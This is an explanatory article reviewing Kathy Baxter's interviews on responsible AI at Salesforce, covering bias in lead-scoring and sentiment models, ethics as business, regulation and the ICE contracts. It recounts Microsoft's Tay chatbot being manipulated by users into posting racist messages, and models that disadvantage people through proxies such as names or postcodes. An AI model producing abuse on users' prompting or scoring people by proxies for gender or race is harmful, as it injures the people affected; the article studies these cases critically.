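# Kathy Baxter's talks, podcasts and interviews on responsible AI in industry

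## Kathy Baxter's job and the record of her appearances

Kathy Baxter is a user researcher who in 2018 became the first person at Salesforce, an American business software company, to work full-time on the ethics of its artificial intelligence. She has since explained that work in podcasts, conference talks and press interviews. Her subject is responsible AI, the practice of looking for the harms an AI system may do to people, reducing them, and disclosing those that remain. She also calls it ethical AI, and her job titles have used both words. *Kathy Baxter*, a World Economic Forum speaker profile, lists her latest title as Vice President and Principal Architect, Responsible AI and Technology.

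Baxter started out in user research, which uses interviews, observation and tests to study how people use a product. It belongs more to applied psychology than to computer science.

### What Salesforce sells, and whom it reaches

In *What do you need to know about AI Ethics*, a December 2020 podcast episode from Radical AI, Baxter says her mother cried at the news that she was leaving Google for Salesforce, because nobody had heard of the company. Salesforce sells customer relationship management software, which companies use to keep customer records and work from them. Baxter says that call-centre agents, phone salespeople and email marketers are most likely working in Salesforce, and that 95 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, use it. That figure comes from an employee, but her argument holds as long as many large companies use the software.

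Salesforce's product names recur in her interviews. Service Cloud is for customer support, Sales Cloud for sales staff, Marketing Cloud for campaigns, and Einstein is the AI platform that runs across them. A company that buys Einstein can build models on its own records, and the people in those records have usually made no agreement with Salesforce and may not know that it is involved. In a newsroom article, Salesforce gives the example of a bank that uses a model with postcode data to decide on loans. Postcodes in the United States often correlate with race, so the model could disadvantage applicants of one race. Salesforce would have supplied the tool, but the bank would have made the decision, and the applicant would have dealt only with the bank.

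Baxter's phrase for such people is "our customers' customers". She used it in Salesforce's *Build Ethics into AI with Kathy Baxter*, an episode of the company's podcast for software administrators, when her title was still user researcher. AI Magazine (2023) quotes her using it at least five years later. The arrangement also limits what her team can do. In Salesforce's *Debiasing AI*, an episode of the company podcast Blazing Trails, she says that "we are just a platform" and that customers can use its general-purpose tools in many ways. Salesforce can decline to build a feature, forbid a use in its terms, or warn the customer on screen, but the customer chooses the data and acts on the result.

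For most of the period her interviews cover, Baxter was discussing predictive AI, meaning models that score or classify. On the Salesforce Developer Podcast in January 2023, she gave the example of a model that classifies an incoming support request as a refund, password or tax question and routes it to the right agent. Another scores sales leads by how likely they seem to buy. Generative AI, such as the model behind ChatGPT, produces text, images or code. In a support centre, it might write the reply itself.

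Predictive AI is easier to check than generative AI because there is usually a right answer to compare its output with. For example, a request either was about a refund or was not. Joshua Rubin, a scientist at a company that sells AI monitoring tools, made this point to Baxter in Fiddler AI's *Managing the Risks of Generative AI with Kathy Baxter*, recorded in January 2024. Baxter added that some generative output is easier to check than others. Instructions for repairing a router are either correct or not, and the system can cite the help article it used, but a marketing email might have dozens of acceptable subject lines, and choosing among them takes judgement. Salesforce now counts AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions, as a third kind of AI, and it divides its own history into predictive, generative and agentic eras.

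### From user research to AI ethics

Baxter earned a bachelor's degree in applied psychology and a master's in engineering psychology, the study of how people and machines work together, from the Georgia Institute of Technology. As a graduate student, she researched software for teaching adults to read, and visited prisons because much of that teaching took place there. She then worked in user research at Oracle, eBay and Google, co-wrote two editions of a textbook on the field's methods, and joined Salesforce in 2015.

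She gave her fullest account of what happened next on the Salesforce Developer Podcast. In 2016 Marc Benioff, the chief executive, announced that Salesforce would become an "AI first" company. Baxter was the researcher for Service Cloud, whose first AI product was to be a chatbot. That March Microsoft had released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter, and within hours it was posting racist messages. Baxter recalls that her reaction was "Oh God, how do we not do that?" She read about how language systems come to produce abuse, shared what she learned with the product team, and then asked the user researchers working on Einstein elsewhere in the company what harm their products might do.

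Baxter says Tay "had to be pulled from Twitter in less than 12 hours", but Microsoft took the bot down about 16 hours after launch, according to *Tay*, a Harvard article on the affair. That error doesn't affect her story, but her explanation of the failure is also incomplete, which matters more for anyone building a chatbot. She says that hostile users fed Tay hateful remarks and that it learned to return them. Users did set out to corrupt it, and it produced some offensive replies of its own, but many of the worst posts were remarks that users had told it to repeat. Cleaner training data, the first safeguard she names, would not have prevented those posts.

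For about 18 months, Baxter worked on ethics on top of her paid job as a user researcher at Salesforce. By 2018, she told VentureBeat in July 2021, she was doing the equivalent of two full-time jobs. She had been emailing Richard Socher, then the company's chief scientist, whose researchers built many of the models, but he hadn't replied. In April 2018 she attended an event of 200 to 250 people where he was due to give the closing speech. She showed her Salesforce badge at the registration desk and said she was supposed to be having coffee with him ("Not very ethical of me", she remarks). The staff told her he was ill and would arrive five minutes before his speech and leave straight after it. So she waited behind a pillar with a view of the door and gave him a three-minute pitch while his assistant collected his badge.

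Socher asked whether she had thought of doing the work full-time as a research scientist. She had not, because she was a psychologist, but she wrote a job description and took it to him in August. He and Benioff both approved it, and six days later she had the job. She expected to have to change career ladders, the series of grades that large companies use to set rank and pay. Socher and the personnel department saw no need, so she stayed on the user research ladder.

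The sources disagree on two dates. VentureBeat's introduction dates the pitch to 2016, but a few lines later Baxter says it was in August 2018, which is surely right. She says that Paula Goldman, the company's first chief ethical and humane use officer, arrived later in 2018, while Salesforce says 2019. A hire around the turn of the year would fit both accounts.

The accounts differ more over who deserves the credit. The company's article starts with Benioff's vision for Einstein, which "inspired" Baxter to help the product teams find risks, and mentions neither Tay nor the wait behind the pillar. The Female Quotient's *Kathy Baxter*, a later profile, gives her more credit and traces Goldman's whole office back to her early warnings about chatbots. Baxter claims less than the profile does, saying that she found a need, did the work unasked and then asked for the post. The administrators'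 podcast lends her account some support, because it shows her already advising on ethics and AI while her title was User Research Architect. She is the only source for the meeting with Socher and the six days, though she gave the same August date and the same number of days in 2021 and in 2023.

### The appearances, and what kind of evidence they are

Salesforce or a business partner was involved in a good share of Baxter's recorded appearances. Salesforce produces the administrators' podcast, the developers' podcast and Blazing Trails. IT Visionaries' *Debiasing AI and Machine Learning With Journalist Jacob Ward and Kathy Baxter* repeats the Blazing Trails episode on a show that Salesforce sponsors, though it looks like an outside interview. Baxter moderated the panel at the 2024 AI Equality Summit, which Salesforce carries on its own streaming site, and two of the three panellists were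 her colleagues. NVIDIA, which interviewed her for its AI Podcast, sells AI chips, and Fiddler sells tools for monitoring AI.

The independent outlets also have ties to Baxter. VentureBeat published its interview to introduce her as a speaker at its coming conference. Baxter has served on the board of EqualAI, the non-profit behind the podcast In AI We Trust?. *Salesforce offers 5 guidelines to reduce AI bias* (Greenberg, 2023) is a news article about the company's guidelines for generative AI, and it reports on a document that Baxter had written with Goldman. These ties do not make her statements false. Salesforce's press office lists her under "spokespeople" on a picture page, *Kathy Baxter, Principal Architect, Responsible AI & Tech* (2024), which fairly describes her role in these appearances.

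Much of the record is also second-hand. The record of her talk at Data Council, a conference for data engineers, consists of an abstract and a biography. So does the record of a keynote on the business of responsible AI, which FWD50's *Kathy Baxter* announces. For her October 2021 session at TC Sessions: SaaS, a TechCrunch conference, the record is an advance notice, which praveenchintu7 (2021) reposted in *Salesforce’s Kathy Baxter and Amazon’s Nashlie Sephus talk keeping AI ethical*. NVIDIA published a summary and two quotations.

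Even the full transcripts contain errors. Software produced the Radical AI transcript, which gives her colleague Yoav Schlesinger's first name as "Yoof" and ROI (return on investment) as "ROIC". The Fiddler AI transcript has similar errors. These rarely obscure her meaning, but they sometimes leave her exact wording uncertain.

| Date | Appearance | Host or interviewer | Format | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
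| Undated, before her 2018 appointment | Salesforce Admins Podcast | Salesforce staff | Podcast, written summary | Bias in customer data |
| Undated, after her 2018 appointment | Data Council | Conference | Talk, abstract | How she created her role |
| March 2020 | NVIDIA AI Podcast | Noah Kravitz | Podcast, short summary | Correcting bias; safeguards in Einstein |
| December 2020 | Radical AI | Dylan Doyle-Burke, Jessie J. Smith | Podcast, full transcript | Ethics inside a technology company |
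| July 2021 | VentureBeat | VentureBeat staff | Written interview | Her role; bias in hiring and promotion |
| October 2021 | TC Sessions: SaaS | TechCrunch, with Nashlie Sephus of Amazon | Conference session, advance notice | Ethical AI in very large companies |
| May 2022 | IT Visionaries, rerun of Blazing Trails | Michael Rivo, with Jacob Ward | Podcast, full transcript | Uses a company should refuse; regulation |
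| January 2023 | Salesforce Developer Podcast | Josh Birk | Podcast, full transcript | Origin of her job; chatbots |
| February 2023 | TechRepublic (Greenberg) | Karl Greenberg | News article | Guidelines for generative AI |
| January 2024 | AI Explained (Fiddler AI) | Joshua Rubin | Podcast, rough transcript | Risks of generative AI |
| July 2024 | Tech Brew | Patrick Kulp | Edited written interview | Regulation; advice to boards |
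| 2024 | AI Equality Summit (Salesforce) | Baxter as moderator | Panel | Inclusive and ethical AI |
| Undated | In AI We Trust? (EqualAI) | Miriam Vogel, Kay Firth-Butterfield | Podcast, episode notes | Checks before a product launch |
| Undated | FWD50 | Conference | Keynote, abstract | The business of responsible AI |

She has also spoken on a panel for The Information, a technology news site. A Salesforce employee moderated an early panel on bias, which ITPro covered in *AI bias must be tackled to avoid it 'unknowingly' harming people*.

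The latest interview in the table is from July 2024, and there is little after it. Stanford Law School's *Kathy Baxter*, a speaker's biography for a conference on AI and law, lists her fellowship at NIST, the American standards institute, as over. She was still a fellow that July, so the biography must be later. AI Council lists *How to Build a Responsible AI Practice* under "2026 Talks", but the entry is probably left over from an old conference page, since it repeats the old Data Council abstract word for word and gives a job title she had left behind years earlier. Her long interviews come from the years of predictive AI and the first two years of ChatGPT. She has said much less in public about AI agents, which Salesforce now puts at the centre of its business. The fuller recent statement is Goldman's book on working with AI, which was announced in *Paula Goldman* and appeared in September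 2026.

Interviewers have seldom pressed Baxter. The Radical AI hosts, both doctoral students at the time according to AIhub's *Radical AI podcast* (2020), introduced her as having worked on ethical AI "for decades", though by her own account she had started four years earlier. They did ask how to persuade managers when fairness costs money, which is among the hardest questions she has been asked. Jacob Ward, a technology journalist and the other guest on Blazing Trails, argued that companies nearly always put shareholder value ahead of their own voluntary rules. He then treated Salesforce as an exception, and the host moved on to regulation.

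Birk came closest to testing her on the company's own products. He asked her for a Salesforce use of AI that people might not expect to go wrong. Baxter said that much of the company's AI was "very vanilla, very boring" and that she couldn't think of a surprising case. Birk then turned to company policy. A few minutes later, while answering another question, she volunteered that the lead-scoring model, one of the first AI features Salesforce released, had been scoring people partly by their first names.

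## Why she says ethics pays, and who must answer for harm

Baxter gave her fullest argument that ethics is good business in December 2020, when the Radical AI hosts asked how to persuade managers to fix a biased model if doing so would reduce revenue. She described her early years at Oracle, where usability engineers had to calculate the return on testing a product before launch because managers preferred to release it and fix it later. She says the calculations showed that late fixes cost much more than early ones, and she thinks the same is true of AI.

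### Ethical debt and the buyers who want trust

She calls what builds up in the meantime ethical debt. The term comes from technical debt, the extra work programmers face later when they choose a quick solution now. In *AI Ethics Maturity Model*, a guide to setting up an ethics team that she first published some years earlier, Baxter (2024) explains that a company takes on ethical debt when it releases a feature that breaks its own AI principles, for example because nobody tested it for bias, or because the team found bias and left it in. Clearing ethical debt can cost far more than clearing technical debt, because the team may have to find new training data and retrain the model, or remove the feature altogether.

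Technical debt creates extra work for the company that takes it on, but ethical debt harms people outside the company. Baxter treats this as a further reason to act early, because poor usability slows people down or leads them into errors, whereas a poor model can result in their being denied credit, bail or parole. But a calculation like Oracle's leaves out harm to outsiders. If a bank rejects a loan applicant because of a biased model, the applicant bears the loss, and the bank and its software supplier may lose nothing unless somebody notices and complains, sues or calls in a regulator. A manager who expects nobody to notice won't expect to save money by fixing the model early. The argument that late repairs cost more is therefore strongest for faults that will be discovered anyway.

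Baxter also argues that business buyers insist on trustworthy AI. She told Fiddler AI in January 2024 that corporate customers demand accuracy, and AI Magazine quoted her in 2023 calling ethical AI "a pressing concern" for them. The demand for accuracy is easy to believe, since customers will soon complain if a company's chatbot gives them the wrong refund terms. It is less certain that buyers demand fairness, because a company may never learn which applicants its model treated unfairly and may not lose money as a result.

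Buyers can also struggle to tell what they are getting. At an online panel The Information held in partnership with Salesforce, Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, worried that non-technical buyers have no framework for choosing the safest model. A cruder example is an advertising video Salesforce released in October 2025, in which hospital patients in Chicago refill prescriptions and book appointments through Agentforce, its AI agent product. According to Bloomberg Government's *Salesforce Touts AI Promise Over Reality in SaaSpocalypse Fight* (2026), little of this was working the following May, and callers still reached a keypad menu and then a human scheduler. A market can reward trustworthy products only if buyers recognise them, though one video doesn't prove that buyers are easily misled.

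Baxter calls the choice between profit and the good of society a false dichotomy. In one of her examples, a shop keeps recommending baby products to someone who bought a baby gift for a colleague. She advises companies to show people why they see a recommendation and let them delete the purchase behind it, which makes recommendations more accurate and earns the company a better return. Salesforce describes a similar change in its marketing software, from targeting people by demographic group to targeting them by interests and behaviour. An advertiser that shows makeup only to women, for example, misses the men who buy it. The abstract of Baxter's 2019 talk for O'Reilly, a technology publisher that ran conferences, states more generally that removing bias increases accuracy, which helps the bottom line.

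### The fix that cost 2 per cent

The main example Baxter gave Radical AI came from a Salesforce team developing a sentiment analysis model, which scores text by how positive or negative it is. An engineer noticed a bias early on, and the team found a small fix that dealt with it but reduced the model's accuracy by 2 per cent. The product manager told Baxter he would happily make that trade. She says such decisions become "no brainers" at a company whose culture puts protecting people first.

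She doesn't name the product, describe the bias or the fix, or say how the team measured bias and accuracy. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) describe one bias that such models are prone to. A model can learn from its training text that a particular name often appears beside bad news, and then score a neutral sentence lower because it contains that name. Ideally, the score would not depend on who the sentence mentions.

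Researchers can measure this kind of bias. MIT OpenCourseWare, the university's free teaching site, describes a method in which a model scores several words for national origins on negative sentiment. The researchers then compare each word's share of the total with an even split. With four nationalities, an even split would give each 25 per cent. If one got 40 per cent and the others 20 per cent each, the distance from the even split would measure the bias, and a good fix would reduce it.

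Without such details, Baxter's 2 per cent could describe different outcomes. If accuracy fell by 2 percentage points, say from 90 to 88 per cent, the model would make 20,000 more mistakes on a million messages. The product manager was right if those mistakes were spread evenly across users and each did little damage. But if they fell mostly on people who write in one dialect, the fix moved the harm from one group to another. This difference matters by Baxter's own standard. Earlier in the interview she objects to dismissing a harm because it reaches only 2 per cent of the population, since the same 2 per cent tend to be harmed every time. The loss of accuracy may also have been smaller than it looked. If the people who labelled the test data shared the bias, a fairer model would disagree with their labels and be marked wrong.

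When the hosts asked about a fix that hurts revenue, Baxter described one that a product manager was glad to accept. Her example doesn't show what to do about a fix that reduces accuracy by 20 per cent, or a profitable feature that nobody can make fair. Her maturity model allows for such cases by recommending minimum scores that a product must reach before launch. It also says that companies shouldn't judge ethics staff on revenue or product launches, so that staff can try to stop a launch without being penalised. Companies need these protections mainly if ethics pays only over years, or sometimes not at all, while managers have quarterly targets to meet.

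Baxter's evidence that ethics pays in the long run is thin. The maturity model opens with a finding from Salesforce's own survey that 90 per cent of consumers think companies have a responsibility to improve the state of the world. It also cites a survey by the consultancy KPMG, which found that people have little trust in AI but expect organisations to use it responsibly, and a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 85 per cent of AI projects would produce erroneous results through 2022 because of bias. Both firms sell advice to companies. More importantly, none of this evidence compares the profits of companies that invested in responsible AI with those of companies that didn't. Even that comparison could mislead, because profitable companies can best afford ethics teams.

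But the same document also cites a survey by FICO, which sells credit scores and analytics software. Asked about AI whose decisions may indirectly affect people's livelihoods, 43 per cent of respondents said they had no responsibilities beyond obeying regulations. The business case had apparently not persuaded them to do more.

Baxter doesn't expect the market to solve the problem alone. She told Radical AI that technology companies reward staff for revenue, clicks and the time people spend in a product, which she called "very, very twisted incentive mechanisms". In July 2021 she told VentureBeat that regulation must stop irresponsible companies from "racing to the ethical bottom". In 2024 she said customers can have an impact by refusing irresponsible products, but that this is "not sufficient".

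She also told Fiddler AI that companies shouldn't treat responsible AI as a way to stand out from competitors, because everyone should want safe products. That weakens the business case, since a safeguard doesn't give a supplier an advantage with customers if every other supplier offers it too. Regulation would help, because a company that tests its models for bias would no longer have to compete with one that saves money by skipping the tests.

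### Builders, buyers and the test pilot

When the Radical AI hosts asked who is responsible for harm, Baxter put the company that builds the technology first, because it decides whether to build it and which safeguards to include. She put whoever uses the technology second. Landlords can use the same product in different ways. Baxter said surveillance cameras with facial recognition in expensive apartment buildings point outward at strangers, while those in public housing often point inward at the residents. Finally, she said lawmakers and society are responsible for setting limits, and cited an Illinois law restricting AI in hiring.

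This division gives Salesforce duties to its customers' customers. Yoav Schlesinger, Baxter's colleague, argues that selling to businesses brings "even greater responsibility" because each customer reaches so many people. Salesforce can meet some of that responsibility through product design. Baxter wants engineers to make it impossible for a customer's administrator to switch on a harmful setting by accident. Salesforce also forbids customers to use its image-recognition AI on faces.

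She expects buyers to ask for a model card before they sign, and to hold off the purchase until they get adequate answers. A model card lists a model's training data, the tests its makers ran, its known biases and its intended uses. Salesforce publishes model cards for its global models, which combine data from several sources and serve many customers. A bank that trains a model on its own records would have to write its own card, because the supplier's card can't cover how the model treats the bank's applicants. On the panel for The Information, Baxter also warned against relying on leaderboard scores and recommended adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

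Baxter said in her 2024 interview that hundreds of people may each look after one element of a system's safety, leaving nobody to hold to account when the system does harm. She calls this the responsibility gap. Her remedy comes from Missy Cummings, a former fighter pilot who has worked with the US Department of Transportation. Many people help to make an aircraft safe, but one test pilot flies it and then signs a statement that it is fit to fly. According to Baxter, Cummings wants a chief AI test pilot to do the same for AI, particularly where safety is at stake, as in self-driving cars.

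In 2020 Baxter had given what sounds like the opposite answer. Asked who inside a company makes sure ethics happens, she said "it really takes a village": engineers, designers, researchers, lawyers and sales staff must all agree that it is a priority. Consequence scanning, a workshop on a feature's possible effects, is one way to bring them together. The two answers are compatible if all these people do the work and one person, the pilot, answers for the result. Having a separate, named executive sign off or refuse launches would also make Baxter's own job easier, because the ethics staff could remain advisers. She says that colleagues who see ethics staff as "the ethics police" stop talking to them and look for ways round them.

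The aircraft comparison fits Salesforce less well than it fits a carmaker. A test pilot flies the finished aircraft, but Salesforce's customers add their own data and decide how to use the product after it leaves Salesforce, so somebody at the customer would have to sign as well. Each signatory would also need the knowledge and the power to say no. Without both, a chief test pilot with a launch date to meet could become "just a rubber stamp", Baxter's phrase for a person who approves an AI system's decisions without the means to judge whether they are accurate and fair.

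### Rules about process

Baxter prefers rules about process because nobody knows how much bias in a data set is too much, whereas food regulators can say how much of a heavy metal is toxic. These rules would cover how a company collects data, evaluates a model, guards against leaks and reports what it finds. She says a company with a bad process may still produce harmless AI, but only by luck. The weakness of this approach is that a company can document every step and still release something harmful. Baxter concedes this and claims only that a good process makes harm less likely. The launch thresholds in her maturity model are compatible with this view, since a company knows its own product and how people will use it.

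Her model for such rules is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the standards institute NIST, which she helped to write. She told Tech Brew in July 2024 that she read a draft during the public comment period and thought, "Oh, my God, this thing isn't usable". She warned NIST that if a motivated expert couldn't use it, nobody else would. The project had nobody from industry, so NIST created a new job code that let her join as an unpaid fellow. She considers the published version "significantly more usable", though she admits she is biased.

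Baxter defends this kind of collaboration by arguing that companies keep their methods secret, so officials can't keep up without the companies' help. The same secrecy gives companies influence over rules that will apply to them. She expected to spend a third year at NIST, working on a testing programme called ARIA, but by November 2024 Salesforce was describing the fellowship as over.

Baxter thinks existing law already covers some uses of AI. The US employment regulator had said it would pursue biased hiring decisions whether a person or an AI made them, and the Food and Drug Administration treats some algorithms as medical devices. She favours having regulators who know their own sector write any new rules. She also wanted a federal privacy law, which Salesforce supported, and a common core of AI rules across countries. She suggested, without giving a source, that about 80 per cent of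 requirements are much the same everywhere, so a company could meet those first and then the local ones.

She was most guarded about SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Asked for her opinion, she praised its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, for his boldness and said the wording needed to be more specific, but did not say whether the bill should pass. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and a year later signed a narrower bill by Wiener that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans. Congress did not pass the privacy law that Baxter hoped for in 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which she had called "a great first step".

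### The immigration contracts

Salesforce's work for the American immigration authorities is a harder case than the sentiment model, because refusing it would mean turning away a customer. US Customs and Border Protection signed a contract for recruitment and communications tools in March 2018. That June, while the government was separating migrant children from their parents at the border, more than 650 Salesforce employees called the agency's actions "inhumane" in a letter and asked Benioff to reconsider the contract.

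Benioff called the separations immoral but said that Salesforce's software had no part in them, according to Fortune's *Marc Benioff Is ‘Proud’ of Salesforce Employees Protesting Contracts With Border Authorities* (2018). He kept the contract, and the company pledged $1 million to help the families. Fortune (2018) reported in July that RAICES, a Texas charity that gives migrants legal help, refused Salesforce's money. Benioff's answer addressed only direct use, not what a supplier owes when its tools help an agency recruit staff but play no part in the practice that people object to. The agency spent $100.7 million on Salesforce products and services between 2018 and June 2021, according to AFSC, a Quaker campaign group.

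In October 2025 the New York Times reported on internal documents about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. The Washington Examiner's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE contract pitch* describes a memo in which Salesforce offered to help ICE hire 10,000 officers and agents quickly, and a presentation on how AI could analyse tips from the public and strengthen investigations. Salesforce replied that it had also worked with the Obama and Biden administrations. *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE*, from the television station KTVU, reports that the company did not dispute that the documents were authentic but said it could not comment on them. The documents do not prove that ICE bought the services.

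Employees and others signed an open letter to Benioff that October, according to TechTarget's *Salesforce layoffs continue as high-ranking executives leave*. Another letter circulated inside Salesforce in February 2026, after Benioff joked at a company event that ICE agents were in the building monitoring international employees. HR Brew's *Salesforce employees respond to CEO Marc Benioff's insensitive ICE comment* (2026) reports over 1,400 signatures. The signatories wanted Benioff to cancel all potential business with ICE, according to Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026). They feared that the agency could use Agentforce to automate tip handling, which could violate Salesforce's own policies on ethical and humane use, according to TechTarget. Baxter's team belongs to the office responsible for ethical and humane use, but her long interviews predate the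 ICE documents and don't show what she thinks of the offer.

Her business case gives Salesforce little reason to refuse such work. The person named in a tip can't take their business elsewhere, and the federal government, which would have to set the limits, is both the buyer and Salesforce's biggest customer. In January 2026 the Army awarded the company a contract that Salesforce (2026) values at $5.6 billion, although Salesforce receives the money only as the Army places orders.

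Other government work is closer to what Baxter has hoped for. In 2020 she wanted AI to speed up benefit claims and feared that agencies would use it to hunt for fraud instead. In 2025 a Salesforce representative called deciding such claims a "very easy use case" for AI agents, which would work through backlogs and recommend decisions to officials, according to Washington Technology's *Salesforce pitches AI agents as the government sheds staff* (2025). Whether this helps claimants depends on how well officials can check the recommendations.

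Employees and the public have pressed Salesforce over ICE more than buyers have. In August 2026, followers of the Buddhist monk Thích Nhất Hạnh, an influence on Benioff, gathered outside Salesforce Tower in San Francisco. Their open letter asked Benioff to end the company's contracts with ICE. *The Buddhist Community Calling Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff to Action* (Madrid-Lilly, 2026) describes the letter as an appeal and an invitation.

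## User research and diverse teams as ways to find harm

Most of Baxter's practical advice is for product teams, not the senior executives who decide whether to turn away a customer, as Salesforce's critics wanted it to do in the immigration cases. Product teams need to work out whom a feature might hurt before they release it, and she recommends user research and diverse teams for this.

### What user researchers notice and miss

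Few people have experience in responsible AI, and Baxter told Fiddler AI that a company unable to hire one of them should consider training its own user researchers. These researchers may already know research ethics, and they are used to "fighting for the user" and seeing a product from someone else's position. Baxter admitted she was biased, having worked as a user researcher for two decades.

People also learn from research ethics to distrust good intentions. In an article for EPIC, a community of researchers who study people for companies, Baxter recalled the Stanford Prison Experiment. Philip Zimbardo designed it to learn why good people do evil things, and had to stop after six days because it was making participants do them. *Beyond Bias* (Geison, 2018) quotes her blaming "hubris" for similar failures in technology companies, where well-meaning people assume their decisions are good.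 She had recently argued with someone who predicted that everyone would soon have a digital assistant. Baxter, who comes from rural Georgia, pointed out that some parents still drive to a library car park so their children can do homework on its wifi.

But she told Radical AI that her old field's focus on individuals is not enough. Small studies easily miss small groups. If a group makes up 2 per cent of users, a study of ten users chosen at random has an 82 per cent chance of including none of them. A researcher would need about 150 participants for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

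Recruiting people from the group solves that problem, but it doesn't reveal a pattern across products. If ten products each harm 2 per cent of people, each product team sees the same small figure whether the products harm different people or the same people ten times. Baxter therefore wants companies to study the effect on society as well.

Salesforce has a further difficulty because its customers' customers don't use its software. A salesperson may be happy with a lead-scoring model that is unfair to the people it scores.

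Baxter recommends social systems analysis in *How to Build Ethics into AI* (2018), a Salesforce post she wrote five months before she got the ethics job. A team using this method first asks whether anyone should build the system, then studies the groups it would affect, for example through fieldwork in their community. Her example is a Chicago police programme that used AI to pick out the people most likely to be involved in gun violence. It didn't reduce crime, but it led police to target some of those people for arrest. Residents could have told the designers about the history behind the police data. She wants teams to ask who benefits and who is harmed at every stage, including after launch. Salesforce can do only part of this itself, since it cannot see its customers' data and would usually need the customers' help to reach the people affected.

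### From the product plan to the checks after launch

Baxter's team at Salesforce starts looking for harm in product plans. She told the Salesforce Developer Podcast that the staff of each product line present what they intend to build over the next two or three releases. Her team doesn't work on every product, so it looks for plans that raise an ethical concern and contacts the product manager. They discuss whether the feature should exist and what could go wrong.

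The next step is consequence scanning. Salesforce said in 2020 that all its product teams had adopted it. People from every role on the team attend, because an engineer and a designer will foresee different problems. Baxter says teams should consider how people might misuse a feature through "intentional malice or alarming stupidity". They should also consider how people who mean no harm might use the feature in ways its makers never thought of.

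The team then assigns each problem to somebody who can fix it. A writer adds on-screen guidance if customers need to understand a risky choice, and an engineer builds a safeguard if the software should prevent it. A separate Data Science Review Board checks training data and models for bias from the prototype onwards.

Finally, the team has to find out whether the safeguards worked. Baxter says a company can never know this without studying the product in use. Checking is also the easiest step to skip, because by then the team has a new release to prepare.

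It is less clear how much harm such methods prevent. In November 2018 Baxter said she had asked the makers of various ethics checklists and toolkits how she would measure success with them, and nobody had an answer. There is now some evidence for personas, the profiles of typical users that user researchers create. In an experiment published in 2025, Bimpe Ayoola and colleagues found that personas led software engineering students to give antisocial features lower priority. But the experiment was a planning exercise and didn't measure harm from a released product.

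### The lead named John

The lead-scoring model that Baxter described to Birk was trained on past sales leads (potential customers). When the team began adding explanations of the scores, it found that the strongest predictor of a good lead was the first name John. The team immediately removed first and last names from the model and told other teams. Baxter says none of Salesforce's models use names.

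She explains that the training data contained far more men than women, and John is the most common male name in the United States. The name was therefore a proxy variable, a data field that stands in for a protected trait, in this case gender.

Her explanation leaves out a step, because a name doesn't predict sales just by being common. Suppose 100 of 1,000 leads are called John, and 20 per cent of all leads buy. If 20 Johns buy, the name doesn't help predict sales, but if 40 buy, the model learns to raise every John's score. So if the name stood in for gender, men in the data must also have bought more often, perhaps because salespeople had put more effort into selling to them. The name's popularity explains only why John ranked above rarer men's names.

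Deleting names stops the model from using them, but it may still favour men. An email address often contains a first name, and a job title is a clue to gender wherever men hold most of the senior posts. Deleting names would also make the bias harder to spot. One common test changes John to Joan and checks whether the score changes. A model that isn't given names will always pass that test, even if men still score higher on average. To find the remaining bias, the team would have to compare the scores of men and women who were equally likely to buy.

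Job titles are harder to deal with than names. As Baxter says, what your mother named you has nothing to do with whether you will buy software. But a job title might matter, since a chief information officer can approve a purchase and an intern can't. Deleting titles could therefore make the model less accurate as well as less biased.

Besides deletion, Baxter recommends "fairness through awareness", which means collecting sensitive data to look for correlations but not basing decisions on those data or their proxies. Maguire (2020), who quotes this recommendation in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, objected that a company that has the data will use them. This is a good objection, and a company can answer it only by keeping the sensitive fields away from the people and models that make the decisions.

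Salesforce built part of this approach into Einstein Discovery, its data analysis product. An administrator marks a field such as race as sensitive, and the software flags other fields that correlate closely with it. Baxter told Business Insider that customers who use postcodes can get a warning like "are you sure you want to do that?" The software doesn't block flagged fields, because the same field can be harmless in another context. A company that makes prostate cancer drugs, for example, has good reason to use gender. The software can miss fields that reveal gender only in combination, and customers can ignore its warnings.

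### Five kinds of bias

Adding more women to the training data might not have fixed the lead-scoring model either. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates why with two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that often fails on women, and she fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a model that underrates female job candidates. He collects more records of women, but the model doesn't improve because it learns from ratings by people who underrated women.

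Baxter described five kinds of bias to TechRepublic in 2023, citing *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021), the final version of this work. The table lists her examples beside the paper's.

| Kind of bias | What goes wrong | Baxter's example | Example from Suresh and Guttag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | The data are accurate but record an unfair world | A model trained on past lending learns not to lend to Black applicants | Image search results for "CEO", when women led 5 per cent of Fortune 500 companies |
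| Representation | The data contain too few examples of a group | A model trained on Western pictures knows only white wedding dresses | An image collection with 45 per cent of its pictures from the United States and 1 per cent from China |
| Measurement | The data record a stand-in for what matters | COMPAS, a tool meant to predict reoffending, predicts who will be arrested again | COMPAS again, since police arrest more people in heavily policed communities |
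| Aggregation | One model serves groups that differ | A model misreads the skull emoji, which some TikTok users adopted to mean laughter | A blood test for diabetes whose results differ between ethnic groups |
| Evaluation | The test data leave out part of the population | The article gives only the researchers' example | Two sets of test photographs in which dark-skinned women made up 7.4 and 4.4 per cent |

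Baxter's examples fit the definitions, though the lending example belongs in two rows. It is also a case of measurement bias, because a model trained on past approvals learns what lenders decided, which is only a stand-in for who would have repaid. Suresh and Guttag allow for such overlaps.

The final paper lists seven kinds of bias, two of which are missing from Baxter's list. One is learning bias, which *Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics* (2023) summarises as modelling choices that widen the gap in performance between groups. The other is deployment bias, which arises when people use a model for something other than its intended purpose. For example, courts have used scores that predict reoffending to help decide the length of sentences. The omission of deployment bias matters more for Salesforce, because its customers decide how to use its tools. The journalist may have shortened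 the list, and Baxter says at the end of the article that companies must consider whom they are using a system on.

### How she persuades colleagues

When Baxter began giving talks inside Salesforce, she showed some of the worst examples of AI she could find. People gasped, told her the presentation was amazing, and then did nothing. When she followed up, teams told her the problem had nothing to do with them because they didn't make parole or policing software.

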